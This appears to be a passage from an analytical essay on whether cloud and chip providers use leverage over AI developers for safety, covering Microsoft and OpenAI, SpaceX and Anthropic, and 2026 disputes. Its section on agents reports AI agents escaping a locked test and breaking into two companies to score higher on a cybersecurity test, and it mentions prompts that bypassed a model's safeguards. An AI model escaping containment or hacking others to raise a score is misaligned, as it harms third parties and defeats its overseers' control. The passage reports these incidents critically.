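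However, SpaceX would be unlikely to leave the chips idle while chips are scarce. It could train Grok on them or rent them to someone else, as it already does with Google for $920 million a month. If it found new tenants for 80 per cent of the chips at the same price, it would lose $1.9 billion a quarter. Anthropic would have trouble replacing the chips. It will soon pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month, more than the average of $1.9 billion a month it spent on all its computing in the second quarter.

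In a shortage, SpaceX would lose less money by carrying out the threat, and Anthropic would have more trouble replacing the servers. In a glut, SpaceX would lose most of the rent and Anthropic could soon find other servers. The strength of the threat therefore depends on the market for chips rather than on how much harm a model might do.

Musk later weakened this warning. In July, responding to a suggestion that he could cripple a competitor, he promised never to cut Anthropic off "in a way that hurt them badly", according to Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Chief Elon Musk Says Anthropic Is ‘Clear AI Leader’*. eWeek's *Elon Musk Says He Was Wrong About Anthropic, Calls It AI Leader* reported that he also replied "That’s not my style". The promise would still allow a small or gradual withdrawal, and it may not have been meant to cover a model that harmed people. But it gives a developer less reason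 to fear the earlier warning.

There is no public sign that SpaceX has used the threat of ending the lease to seek changes in Anthropic's testing. A warning could stay private, but outsiders would soon know if SpaceX did end the lease because, according to Cape Fear Advisors, a US company must promptly disclose the end of a contract this important.

### How developers spread their risk

Microsoft lost much of its power to withhold compute from OpenAI before it lost its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models through its cloud. It was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025. It then kept only a right of first refusal, meaning that OpenAI had to offer it the chance to supply new capacity before going elsewhere, and it gave up that right in October 2025. An agreement on 27 April 2026 ended its exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to other companies through its cloud. HotHardware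 lists OpenAI's deals with other providers, including a $38 billion contract with AWS, a reported $300 billion arrangement with Oracle, and deals with Google Cloud and the data-centre company CoreWeave. OpenAI made most of these deals in 2025, although HotHardware presents them all as following the April agreement.

Anthropic has spread its work further, across Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and graphics processors from Nvidia and AMD. According to UA.News, it has written software that distributes jobs among all four, partly to depend less on any one supplier. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, partners provide the land, electricity and staff for data centres in which Anthropic leases the computing capacity. Anthropic can also sell its models without relying on any single distributor. In a funding announcement on the website of GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, Anthropic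 described Claude as the first frontier model available on all three of the largest clouds.

New capacity may soon weaken SpaceX's position. AMD plans to deliver the first gigawatt of chips for Anthropic in the first half of 2027, and the data-centre company TeraWulf will add about 0.4 gigawatts from late 2027. Cape Fear Advisors expects Anthropic to give up SpaceX's chips first once it has other chips it has already paid for. According to an unconfirmed summary of a meeting with analysts, which circulated in November, Anthropic would end the SpaceX contract by mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the chips back but expected the opposite.

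After a contract is signed, the data centre still has to be brought into operation, as an analyst points out in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge*. A new site may lack chips, permits or electricity. Moving a training run is also harder than moving a website, because engineers must adapt the software to a different chip and check that it still works. AWS remains Anthropic's main cloud provider and training partner, so a sudden break with Amazon would probably do more damage than Amazon's share of total capacity suggests.

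A calculation shows how much the number of suppliers matters. Suppose a developer rents equal amounts of compute from each supplier, one of them cuts it off, and each of the others can provide 10 per cent more within three months.

| Suppliers before the cut-off | Capacity lost at first | Still missing after three months |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 12% |
| 3 | 33% | 27% |
| 2 | 50% | 45% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

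A supplier's power grows faster than its share of the market as its competitors disappear, because fewer companies are left to fill a larger gap. If the others have no spare capacity, the developer stays at the figures in the middle column. A developer with five suppliers might ignore a demand for a month of extra testing and accept a 12 per cent loss of capacity, but with only two it would probably agree to the testing. It would also have to agree to a worse demand, such as a higher price or a delay meant to help the supplier's own model.

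A developer that buys compute from several companies can look more independent than it is, because those companies may rely on the same chip suppliers. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) notes that Broadcom helps design Google's TPUs and is connected with $161.2 billion of Anthropic's equipment leases. Nvidia's chips are in both SpaceX's and Microsoft's data centres. If Nvidia refused to sell to any company that served Anthropic, several of Anthropic's suppliers would run short of chips at the same time, although Nvidia would anger some of its own largest customers.

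The number of suppliers may fall. Musk predicts that many of the more than 200 smaller companies that rent out AI chips will fail, because lenders have almost stopped financing those without other income. He has an interest in saying so, since SpaceX competes with these companies and has other income. Most of these companies are too small to replace Amazon or SpaceX as a supplier to Anthropic, but together they could make up part of a shortfall in its computing capacity.

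Suppliers could also agree to refuse service to a developer that skipped its tests, leaving it without a supplier. Companies that compete with each other and with the developer would risk breaking competition law by doing this. A law like the one Heim and colleagues proposed would avoid this problem by binding every supplier in a country, but a developer could still look for servers abroad.

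## What Microsoft did with its influence over OpenAI

SpaceX has only warned that it might act against Anthropic, but Microsoft has pressed OpenAI with requests for years, and a lawsuit has made many of them public. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and sued it in 2024, claiming that it had betrayed its charitable mission and that Microsoft had helped. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reviewed more than 200 documents from the case and describes the exhibits as a partial record, selected to support Musk's claims. Musk's lawyers had no reason to include any email in which Microsoft asked for more safety testing, though Microsoft's lawyers could have shown one to the jury.

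### What the contracts gave Microsoft

Microsoft made three large investments in OpenAI, each with a technology agreement. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers described the terms in a January 2026 ruling, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw).

| Investment | Most that Microsoft could receive in return | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019, $1 billion | $20 billion | Microsoft builds a supercomputer, becomes the only cloud supplier, and alone may sell one OpenAI model for a year |
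| March 2021, $2 billion | $12 billion | More computing capacity and wider rights to sell the technology |
| January 2023, $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20 per cent a year from January 2025 | More computing capacity and wider rights again |

The three limits add up to $92 billion. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, projected the same return on the investments in a January 2023 memo to the company's board, according to GeekWire's report on the trial, where Musk's lawyers produced the memo. In 2019 Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, thought the limits were so high that they hardly mattered. She expected that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would earn far more from selling it cloud services than from the investment.

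During the year when only Microsoft could sell the 2019 model, OpenAI could not release it as open source. This protected Microsoft's sales. It may also have helped safety, because a developer cannot take back a model once it is open source. No public document gives safety as Microsoft's reason.

Microsoft also had a veto over what the 2019 partnership agreement called "Major Decisions", according to an internal OpenAI memo that GeekWire quotes. These included changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, mergers and dissolution. They needed approval from investors who had put in a majority of the outside money, and Microsoft had put in 85 per cent of it. The reported list does not include the release of a model, so Microsoft could not have used this veto to stop OpenAI from cutting its escape test to ten runs.

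Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that Microsoft also had the right to take part in major decisions affecting the sale of OpenAI's technology and to place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026). In future, Microsoft may place one employee there for every ten that OpenAI has. Nadella described access to the technology as central to Microsoft's willingness to invest.

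### Pressure for revenue

Microsoft's best-documented requests before November 2023 were about money. Mira Murati, then a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote in notes from 2022 that the goal people at the company mentioned most often that year was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, needed OpenAI to reach it before they could justify investing up to $10 billion more. OpenAI responded by expanding its sales and marketing team.

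This evidence about Microsoft is second-hand. Altman may have exaggerated Microsoft's demand to motivate the staff, and Murati has testified that he told her something false on another occasion. Nadella's text messages are better evidence. In mid-January 2023, Nadella asked when OpenAI would start charging for ChatGPT. Altman said the company hoped to be ready by the end of the month but could be flexible, and asked what Nadella preferred. "Overall getting this in place sooner is best", Nadella replied. Two weeks later, he asked how many people had subscribed.

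OpenAI launched the subscription on 1 February, about when it had already planned to, so Nadella's reply probably changed little. But the exchange shows how easily a large investor can make its wishes known, since Altman asked and Nadella answered by text without using any contractual right.

### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI also created a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models. According to Microsoft, the companies agreed on capability thresholds above which the board had to review a model before it was first released or later used in other products. The review included finding out what the model could do. The companies set up this process in 2021, before any law required one, and used it for several models, including GPT-4.

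The joint board's review before release is the strongest evidence that Microsoft used its position for safety. It comes early enough to catch a shortened test, and the board did not approve everything. In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" improvements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*.

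But the process depended on both companies submitting their models to it, and Microsoft reportedly failed to do so. In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without telling them or waiting for the joint board's clearance, and against OpenAI's advice, according to an April 2026 *New Yorker* investigation summarised in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors about the test.

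The other known problem began at OpenAI. Murati, who had become chief technology officer, testified in a video deposition that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the joint board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that when a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, Murati answered "No". She had checked with Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI as its general counsel, according to TechYes' *Openai musk v altman mira murati* (2026). Her answer shows that Altman gave a false reason for going around the board, but it does not establish whether the model actually skipped the review or whether Microsoft knew.

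Some coverage mixes up the two incidents. In The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become the next IBM*, former director Tasha McCauley says Altman falsely claimed that lawyers had cleared GPT-4 Turbo for launch in India without a review. Microsoft ran its Indian test in 2022, and OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, so these were probably separate events.

In India, Microsoft rushed and OpenAI advised caution. This reverses the roles in the case for supplier oversight, where the provider restrains a developer that is tempted to rush. Microsoft could do this because it had access to the model and owned a search engine to put it in. A company that only rented out servers would have had no way to do the same and little motive to try.

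Both incidents also show how hard it is to oversee a company that controls the information its overseers receive. OpenAI's directors had full legal authority over the company, yet Toner and McCauley learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on social media. Microsoft had no such authority and relied on many of the same managers for information.

### Five days in November 2023

In November 2023, four of OpenAI's directors decided to dismiss Altman: Toner, McCauley, the technology executive Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. They relied partly on a report by Sutskever that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment unsuited to developing safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can do. On the evening of 16 November, they told Murati that she would be interim chief executive.

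The directors did not consult Microsoft before firing Altman on Friday 17 November. Murati called Nadella and Scott 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman. In its public statement, OpenAI said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board. By that night, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its head of research had resigned, and many employees were telling Altman that they would leave too.

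At 7.42 on the morning of Saturday 18 November, Nadella texted Altman, "I have one idea". By evening, Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and were ready to register it when the state office opened on Monday. Smith wrote that Microsoft would fund the subsidiary and support Altman "in whatever way is needed".

On Sunday 19 November, the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. That night, Nadella announced that Microsoft was prepared to hire Altman and key members of the team. Microsoft estimated that hiring OpenAI's staff would cost about $25 billion, including the cost of matching the shares employees would give up by leaving. This was nearly twice what it had promised to invest in OpenAI.

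By Monday 20 November, hundreds of employees had said they would go to Microsoft. Sutskever later testified that the remaining directors met Anthropic at some point after the dismissal to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would lead the combined company.

On Tuesday 21 November, Altman and Microsoft's executives exchanged texts about who should join a new board. Nadella, Scott and Smith suggested about a dozen people, including former executives of Xerox, Netflix and the Gates Foundation, according to GeekWire's *Strong, strong no*. Nadella opposed Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director. Scott called Greene a "strong, strong no". Altman then proposed a board of D'Angelo, the technology executive Bret Taylor and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers. Smith called Summers "too risky", but Altman was willing to accept him, and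 Nadella asked for Summers's phone number. OpenAI announced Altman's return that night.

Microsoft did not get everything it wanted, since Summers joined the board despite Smith's objection. But Greene and Gordon did not join, and Sue Desmond-Hellmann, the former head of the Gates Foundation, whom Nadella had suggested, became a director in March 2024. Microsoft also pushed for an observer seat, which it gave up eight months later, according to Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024).

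Fortune's *In the battle to bring Altman back to OpenAI* (2023), published during the crisis, pointed out that Nadella could threaten to cut off OpenAI's computing power and withhold the next instalment of cash. OpenAI might have been able to sue, but its business would have suffered serious damage first. No public account shows Nadella making either threat.

Microsoft's offer of jobs was enough to put pressure on OpenAI's directors. An employee who resigned in protest would otherwise have lost unvested shares and had to look for work, but the offer let them follow Altman to Microsoft and expect similar pay. The directors could still keep Altman out, but they might then be in charge of a company with hardly any staff. Like a successful threat to sell shares, the offer cost Microsoft almost nothing, because Altman and the employees stayed at OpenAI and Microsoft never had to spend the $25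 billion.

Microsoft's behaviour supports premise 3, that large shareholders speak up when they cannot easily leave. Nadella called investing in OpenAI a "one-way door" because Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for its own researchers. When the investment was in danger, Microsoft acted within a day.

However, Microsoft was effective partly because it was less locked in than it looked. It could not easily sell its stake, but it had a licence to OpenAI's technology and could hire the people who had built it, so it could have continued the work elsewhere. Discussing at the trial what would have happened if OpenAI had collapsed, Nadella said, "We have agency". A provider without that alternative, such as one that only owned shares and rented out servers, would have had less bargaining power.

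### What the witnesses said, and how the trial ended

Nadella testified on 11 May 2026 and denied demanding Altman's return, according to The Indian Express. He also denied that Microsoft had pressed the directors to bring Altman back, though the priority had been stability, Republic World's *Amateur City* reports. But McCauley, a former director, said that to the best of her recollection "Satya wanted to restore things to as they had been", and that the directors thought this was wrong.

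Both accounts could be true. Nadella could have told the directors what Microsoft preferred without demanding it, and the job offer would still have put pressure on them. Nadella had reason to play down Microsoft's part because Microsoft was a defendant. McCauley, who had lost the dispute and left the board, was recalling a conversation from two and a half years earlier.

Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, voted to dismiss Altman and five days later voted for Altman's return. He told the court that he changed his vote because he feared the turmoil would destroy OpenAI, not because Altman had answered the accusations. He also said that he had stayed off the internet that weekend and did not know at first about Microsoft's plan for a subsidiary. His change of mind therefore fits the explanation that Microsoft's influence was indirect, and that the risk of a mass departure mattered more than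 anything Nadella said to the directors.

Nadella was open about Microsoft's commercial motives, which were to reassure its customers and to hire Altman and Brockman before they could start a competitor or join Google or Musk. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* quotes him as saying, "We wanted to hang on to the band." Nadella also said that Greene and Gordon were unacceptable candidates because of their ties to companies that competed with Microsoft in AI. He said that Altman's side had started the discussion of candidates and that the board could have ignored Microsoft's views.

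Musk's lawyer asked why none of the people Nadella suggested for the board had a background in safety. Nadella replied that safety had not seemed to be the problem, and that OpenAI needed directors with enough maturity to keep it from blowing up. Sutskever had written otherwise in his report, but there is no sign that Nadella had seen it. Nadella testified that he asked directors several times what Altman had done and never got a specific answer.

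Because the directors did not explain why they had removed Altman, Microsoft had no chance to take their side, and November 2023 is a poor test of whether it would override a safety objection it understood. Microsoft's response is still informative, because it worked to restore the old management and offered to hire Altman before it knew why he had been removed. A bank would want an explanation before it offered to hire a borrower's ousted chief executive.

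The trial did not settle how much pressure Microsoft had applied. On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. It never considered the merits of the case (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*) or whether Microsoft had aided a breach of charitable trust (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*). The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed all the claims, including the one against Microsoft, according to Microsoft's law firm, Dechert (2026). Musk promised to appeal (International Business Times, 2026, *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*).

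### The price of Microsoft's consent in 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would abandon the structure that limited investors' returns. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive who works on acquisitions and investments, testified that Microsoft had "zero voting rights" at OpenAI, but he confirmed that Microsoft's approval rights from 2019 covered this conversion. A funding round led by SoftBank depended on completing the conversion by the end of 2025, so OpenAI would lose that money if Microsoft did not sign in time.

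The two companies argued mainly about how much of the new company Microsoft should own. Microsoft's adviser, Morgan Stanley, estimated that OpenAI was worth $122–177 billion, while OpenAI's adviser, Goldman Sachs, estimated $353 billion. A lower estimate helped Microsoft because its old claim on profits was capped. If the claim was worth $60 billion, for example, it would convert into 40 per cent of a company worth $150 billion but only 17 per cent of one worth $353 billion. In September 2025 they agreed on 32.5 per cent. New shares for other investors reduced this to about 27 per cent by the time the deal closed on 28 October.

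Microsoft also got rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032 and a promise that OpenAI would buy $250 billion of its cloud services. In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing contracts. The deal also removed the limit on Microsoft's returns.

Removing the limit on Microsoft's return gave it more reason to favour risk. In the earlier example, a supplier with 10 per cent of a developer could expect $10 billion if the developer took care. If the developer rushed, the supplier had an even chance of $24 billion or nothing, which averages $12 billion. Limiting the supplier's return to $15 billion would reduce that average to $7.5 billion, so it would prefer care. Hood may have been right in 2019 that Microsoft's limits were too high to matter. By October 2025, when the two companies removed them, the limits had risen to about $104 billion, but Microsoft's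 new stake was worth $135 billion, so they had probably begun to matter.

The deal also changed what would happen if OpenAI built AGI. Under the earlier agreements, OpenAI's board could declare that the company had done so, and Microsoft would then lose access to later models. The nonprofit's directors could therefore keep the most powerful technology away from their largest investor. They could also have made the declaration early, to escape an expensive contract. Microsoft had an incentive to deny that any model qualified as AGI.

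Under the 2025 terms, an independent panel must decide whether OpenAI has reached AGI, and Microsoft keeps its rights to the technology until 2032 whatever the panel decides. Using an outside panel is sensible because both companies have billions of dollars at stake in the decision. However, the panel will not assess safety, so it could declare that a model is AGI even if the model failed every security test.

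The panel shows that a provider and a developer can agree to let outsiders judge a model. Microsoft and OpenAI could have agreed to outside safety tests in the same way. GeekWire's account of the negotiations mentions no safety condition among Microsoft's requests, though someone may have raised one in private and OpenAI may have refused it.

Such a condition could have cost Microsoft little. If outside testing had cost OpenAI $1 billion in delays, and OpenAI had wanted compensation in shares, Microsoft would have had to accept a stake 0.2 percentage points smaller at the October 2025 valuation of $500 billion. That is a small fraction of the range over which it had just negotiated.

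OpenAI accepted safety terms in the same restructuring, including the Foundation committee's power to halt a release, but no public account attributes those terms to Microsoft.

### The aims behind the requests

Microsoft got much of what it asked for without a director or a vote. This is good evidence that providers can make themselves heard (premise 5) and that developers respond (premise 6), but mainly in commercial matters. Microsoft's known requests were for earlier revenue, a stable partner, directors without ties to competitors, and a larger share of the company. Most of the evidence therefore counts against premise 4, that providers would speak up for safer practice.

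A defender of Microsoft could argue that keeping OpenAI stable was a safety measure. If OpenAI had collapsed, hundreds of engineers might have moved to companies with weaker reviews, and Microsoft would have lost the joint safety board through which it could examine new models. This is a reasonable argument for keeping the team together, but it does less to explain the objection to Greene, which Nadella attributed to competition with Google. There is also no sign that anyone at Microsoft made the argument at the time.

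Safety work may also leave less evidence than deals do. If the joint board made OpenAI fix a dangerous fault in GPT-4, neither company would have had much reason to publicise it, and Musk's lawyers would have had even less. The two unapproved improvements to GPT-4 suggest that the board had some effect. But OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which studied how to control extremely powerful AI, shortly after Sutskever left in May 2024, and there is no public sign that Microsoft objected.

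Most of these episodes are weak evidence of how Microsoft would choose between safety and revenue, because nobody seems to have asked it to. The closest case is the Indian test, which Microsoft reportedly ran even though a safety review was in place and OpenAI had advised against going ahead.

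## How providers acted in the safety disputes of 2026

Before 2026, Microsoft rarely had to choose between safety and revenue in its dealings with OpenAI. Three events in 2026 gave providers more reason to take a side. The Pentagon penalised Anthropic for limiting military use of Claude, agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies' computers, and the heads of both developers called for slower progress. If locked-in providers oversee safety, they should have spoken up about these events. In June Amazon also warned about an Anthropic model, unprompted by any of them.

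### The Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use

The US Defense Department wanted AI companies to permit "all lawful uses" of their models, but Anthropic would not allow the military to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. In early March 2026 the department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred contractors from using Claude in defence work. Anthropic sued, and on 27 March a judge in San Francisco blocked the government from acting on the label while that case continued (Metz, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*). An appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation in September (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026).

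*Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth shortly before the designation and declined to take Anthropic's side when the company came up. Jassy also discussed the dispute with Amodei, Reuters reported on 4 March in *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026). Nobody has reported what advice Jassy gave.

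Other investors wanted a settlement. Some told Reuters they were frustrated that Amodei had antagonised officials, while others thought he could not give in without alienating employees and customers. Mathews (2026) interviewed six investors for *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* and found them divided as well. One expected Anthropic to gain more support than it lost from the dispute, and another disagreed with the company's position.

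An investor who cared only about revenue had good reason to want the dispute settled. The Pentagon contract was worth about $200 million, or roughly 1 per cent of Anthropic's annual revenue. Business customers supplied about 80 per cent of that revenue, or about $15 billion a year at the time. If the label drove away a tenth of that business, Anthropic would lose $1.5 billion a year, more than seven times the value of the contract. Such an investor might have urged Anthropic to drop its limits, but no public report shows that Amazon or any other provider did.

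As suppliers and distributors, the cloud companies helped Anthropic. Hegseth had said that military contractors would have to stop using Claude in every part of their business. *Tech giants say Anthropic tools will remain available for nondefense work* (2026) reports that by 6 March Microsoft, Google and Amazon had all said they would keep offering Claude for work unrelated to defence. Microsoft told CNN that its lawyers had studied the designation and concluded that it allowed this. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue came through these three clouds, so their narrow reading of the designation probably protected Anthropic more than any public statement could have, and it also protected their own fees. Amazon meanwhile helped its defence customers switch to other models on AWS.

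Microsoft went further and, on 10 March, asked the San Francisco court for permission to file a brief supporting a temporary halt to the designation (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft complained that the department had given itself six months to stop using Claude but had given contractors no time, so Microsoft would have to rebuild products immediately. It hoped that a pause would lead to a negotiated settlement. Microsoft also came close to endorsing both of Anthropic's limits by writing that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance or let autonomous machines start a war.

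The brief is the clearest public support that any provider gave to a developer's safety policy in this dispute. But Microsoft described its interest in the case as that of a government contractor and business partner of Anthropic, without mentioning its shares. It would have faced the same costs even if it owned none, so its support is weak evidence about whether owners who cannot leave speak up.

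The other providers mostly let trade associations speak for them. On 4 March a group whose members include Amazon and Nvidia wrote to the department to express concern, without naming Anthropic. Bloomberg's *Tech Groups Urge Trump to Drop Anthropic Supply-Chain Risk Label* (2026) reports that groups representing Google and others asked President Trump to reconsider. These letters were about the penalty and its effects on the industry, which a company could oppose even if it thought Anthropic's limits were foolish.

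Google was also competing for the Pentagon's business. By February its Gemini model was available on the Pentagon's unclassified systems, and Google had lifted the usual safeguards, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). OpenAI and xAI had done the same. Anthropic, in which Google owned a large stake, was refusing terms similar to those Google had accepted. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, joined 36 other engineers and researchers from Google and OpenAI in a brief supporting Anthropic, GeekWire reported, but they did not speak for their employers.

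Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in February that the conflict between the Pentagon and Anthropic was "not the end of the world", according to TechRadar's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says conflict between Pentagon and Anthropic*. When asked in March how Anthropic could have handled the negotiations better, he replied, "Warning is good, scaring is less good", according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Huang Urges Tech Leaders to Avoid AI Fearmongering* (2026).

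### Amazon's warning about Fable 5

Amazon was much more willing to speak up three months later. Anthropic had kept its Mythos model from general release because of its ability to hack software. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a version with safeguards meant to stop customers from using that ability. Amazon's researchers tested Fable after the launch and found a series of prompts that got around the safeguards. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026).

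On 11 June Jassy raised the problem with senior officials in the Trump administration. The government then ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by switching both models off worldwide for several weeks.

Amazon's report of the fault is the best public evidence that a provider will act on a developer's safety failure. Amazon found the fault without any known right to see Anthropic's own test results, and reported it even though a shutdown would hurt both its stake in Anthropic and its sales of Claude. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) asked why a major investor would do something so damaging to the company. Amazon may have feared attacks on its own cloud and its customers, which would fit the earlier argument that providers gain most clearly from better security. It may also have wanted to keep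 the government's trust. Amazon also develops models that compete with Claude, though no public evidence shows that this was a motive.

It is also unclear how deliberate the warning was. Fortune reports that Jassy mentioned the problem on an already scheduled call, while Axios says Amazon called officials to share a report. Amazon had at most two days between the launch and Jassy's warning to settle the matter privately with Anthropic.

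Amazon may not have caused the shutdown. Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* described Jassy as one of several technology leaders who had raised concerns, and Nolan (2026) listed fears about unauthorised Chinese access among the other reported reasons. The government ordered the restrictions. Amazon supplied information that an overseer would need, but it used no vote, contract right or threat to withhold servers. Its warning came after the release, too late to prevent the launch. After this episode, developers may hesitate to give Amazon early access to their next models.

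### Agents that broke out of their tests

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic later disclosed break-ins by its own models.

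Providers had an unusually strong reason to demand changes, because their customers worry about intruders and a developer might not have to delay a profitable product to stop these break-ins. A provider could have asked OpenAI to cut its test machines off from the internet, or to report any escape within 72 hours. There is no public sign that Microsoft, Amazon, Google or Nvidia made such a request, attached a new condition to its contracts or reduced its supply.

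The known changes came from sources other than the providers. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI then paused some of its training and restricted access to the unreleased model involved. Altman said the incident had forced the pause, and did not attribute it to an investor.

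Amazon's public response was general. In an interview released on 23 October, Jassy called cybersecurity a more pressing concern than stories about AI destroying humanity, according to Huxiu's *亚马逊CEO 深度访谈* (2026). He proposed that companies use AI agents to repair flaws in their software within minutes. A month later the head of AWS, Matt Garman, published advice on safer agents, which Hindustan Times' *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a ‘kill switch’* summarised. He advised developers to give agents no more permissions than the person operating them, monitor them continuously and stress test the controls. He added that good engineering might mean halting work on a new model even while rivals released theirs.

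Garman's advice is sensible, and some of it bears directly on the break-ins, but he addressed the whole industry and attached no consequence to ignoring it. Amazon was in a strong position to attach one, because it could have offered scarce servers first to developers with better controls. Jassy said in the same October interview that AWS had sold all its capacity for 2026 and most of it for 2027, and that the leading developers would pay a large premium for more. He discussed the queue as a commercial matter, promising that AI developers would not crowd out Amazon's long-standing customers.

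Huang took the opposite position two days after OpenAI's disclosure, urging policymakers not to restrict AI over scenarios that had not materialised, according to Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026). He was arguing mainly against predictions of human extinction and mass unemployment, but an AI agent had by then already escaped human control. In November, after both developers' disclosures, Nvidia went ahead with its $10 billion purchase of Anthropic shares.

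### The call to slow development

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement in late July asking the US government to help build the tools for a coordinated slowdown. On 12 September, Amodei called for developers to improve their models' abilities more slowly and to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. Altman and Musk agreed.

Microsoft's Nadella supported the idea the next day, welcoming "deliberate pacing" and embedded evaluators (Raj, 2026, *AI must help humanity or it's not worth pursuing*). Earlier in the summer, he had praised a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a standards body that would review models before release (Axios, *AI godfathers converge on regulations*).

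Nadella combined this with the commercial argument that a handful of companies must not control the technology, and that businesses should be able to own their models instead of depending on one provider. NDTV's *'Not Worth Pursuing If...'* reported that Microsoft also promised a code of conduct for its own models. Microsoft is both OpenAI's largest investor and a developer trying to catch up with it. Slower progress at the frontier would give Microsoft more time to catch up, so its support for pacing would make sense even if it owned no part of OpenAI.

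The same problem arises with Google. Hassabis backed a more measured approach, but he runs a laboratory that competes with Anthropic and OpenAI. His support shows what Google wants as a developer but is not evidence that Google used its stake in Anthropic to ask for anything.

Amazon said nothing until late on 16 September, when it answered a question from Reuters. A spokesperson said developers should release models only after rigorous testing and with strong safeguards, according to Reuters' *Amazon enters AI safety fray, calls for "rigorous testing," safeguards*. The company did not call for a slowdown or say whether it would join the other companies' safety work.

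Nvidia opposed the call outright. On 14 September, Trump phoned Huang, who was on stage at a conference and put him on loudspeaker. Trump objected to slowing AI down, and Huang told him that he was right and that "we" would not let it happen, according to Tiền Phong's *CEO Nvidia bật loa ngoài cho hàng trăm người nghe cuộc gọi*. In CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*, Huang said development should go "as fast as we can". Later that month, at the White House, he questioned Amodei about his warnings, according to *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei's AI warnings at the White House* (Stan, 2026), which cites a *Wall Street Journal* account.

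Huang does not oppose every safety measure. He also told CBS that companies should never ship unsafe products, and in August he had said laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control, according to *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026). He would let each developer decide whether to slow down. But a developer that fears losing customers to its rivals will find it hard to pause alone, which is why Amodei and Altman wanted others to slow down too.

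| Provider | Pentagon dispute | Agent break-ins | Call to slow down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Supported Anthropic in court and came close to endorsing its limits | No known request | Welcomed pacing and outside evaluators |
| Amazon | Declined to take Anthropic's side with Hegseth, but kept selling Claude | General engineering advice | Supported testing, without backing a slowdown |
| Google | Kept selling Claude and offered the Pentagon its own model | No known request | Head of its AI laboratory supported it |
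| Nvidia | Advised against scaring people | Argued against new restrictions | Opposed it |

The providers' responses to the slowdown roughly match their financial interests. In the earlier hypothetical delay for testing, Microsoft gained, Nvidia lost the most, and Amazon, whose public position was lukewarm, could gain or lose. But four companies are too few to establish a pattern, and Microsoft's and Google's interests as developers explain their positions about as well.

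### What public silence can show

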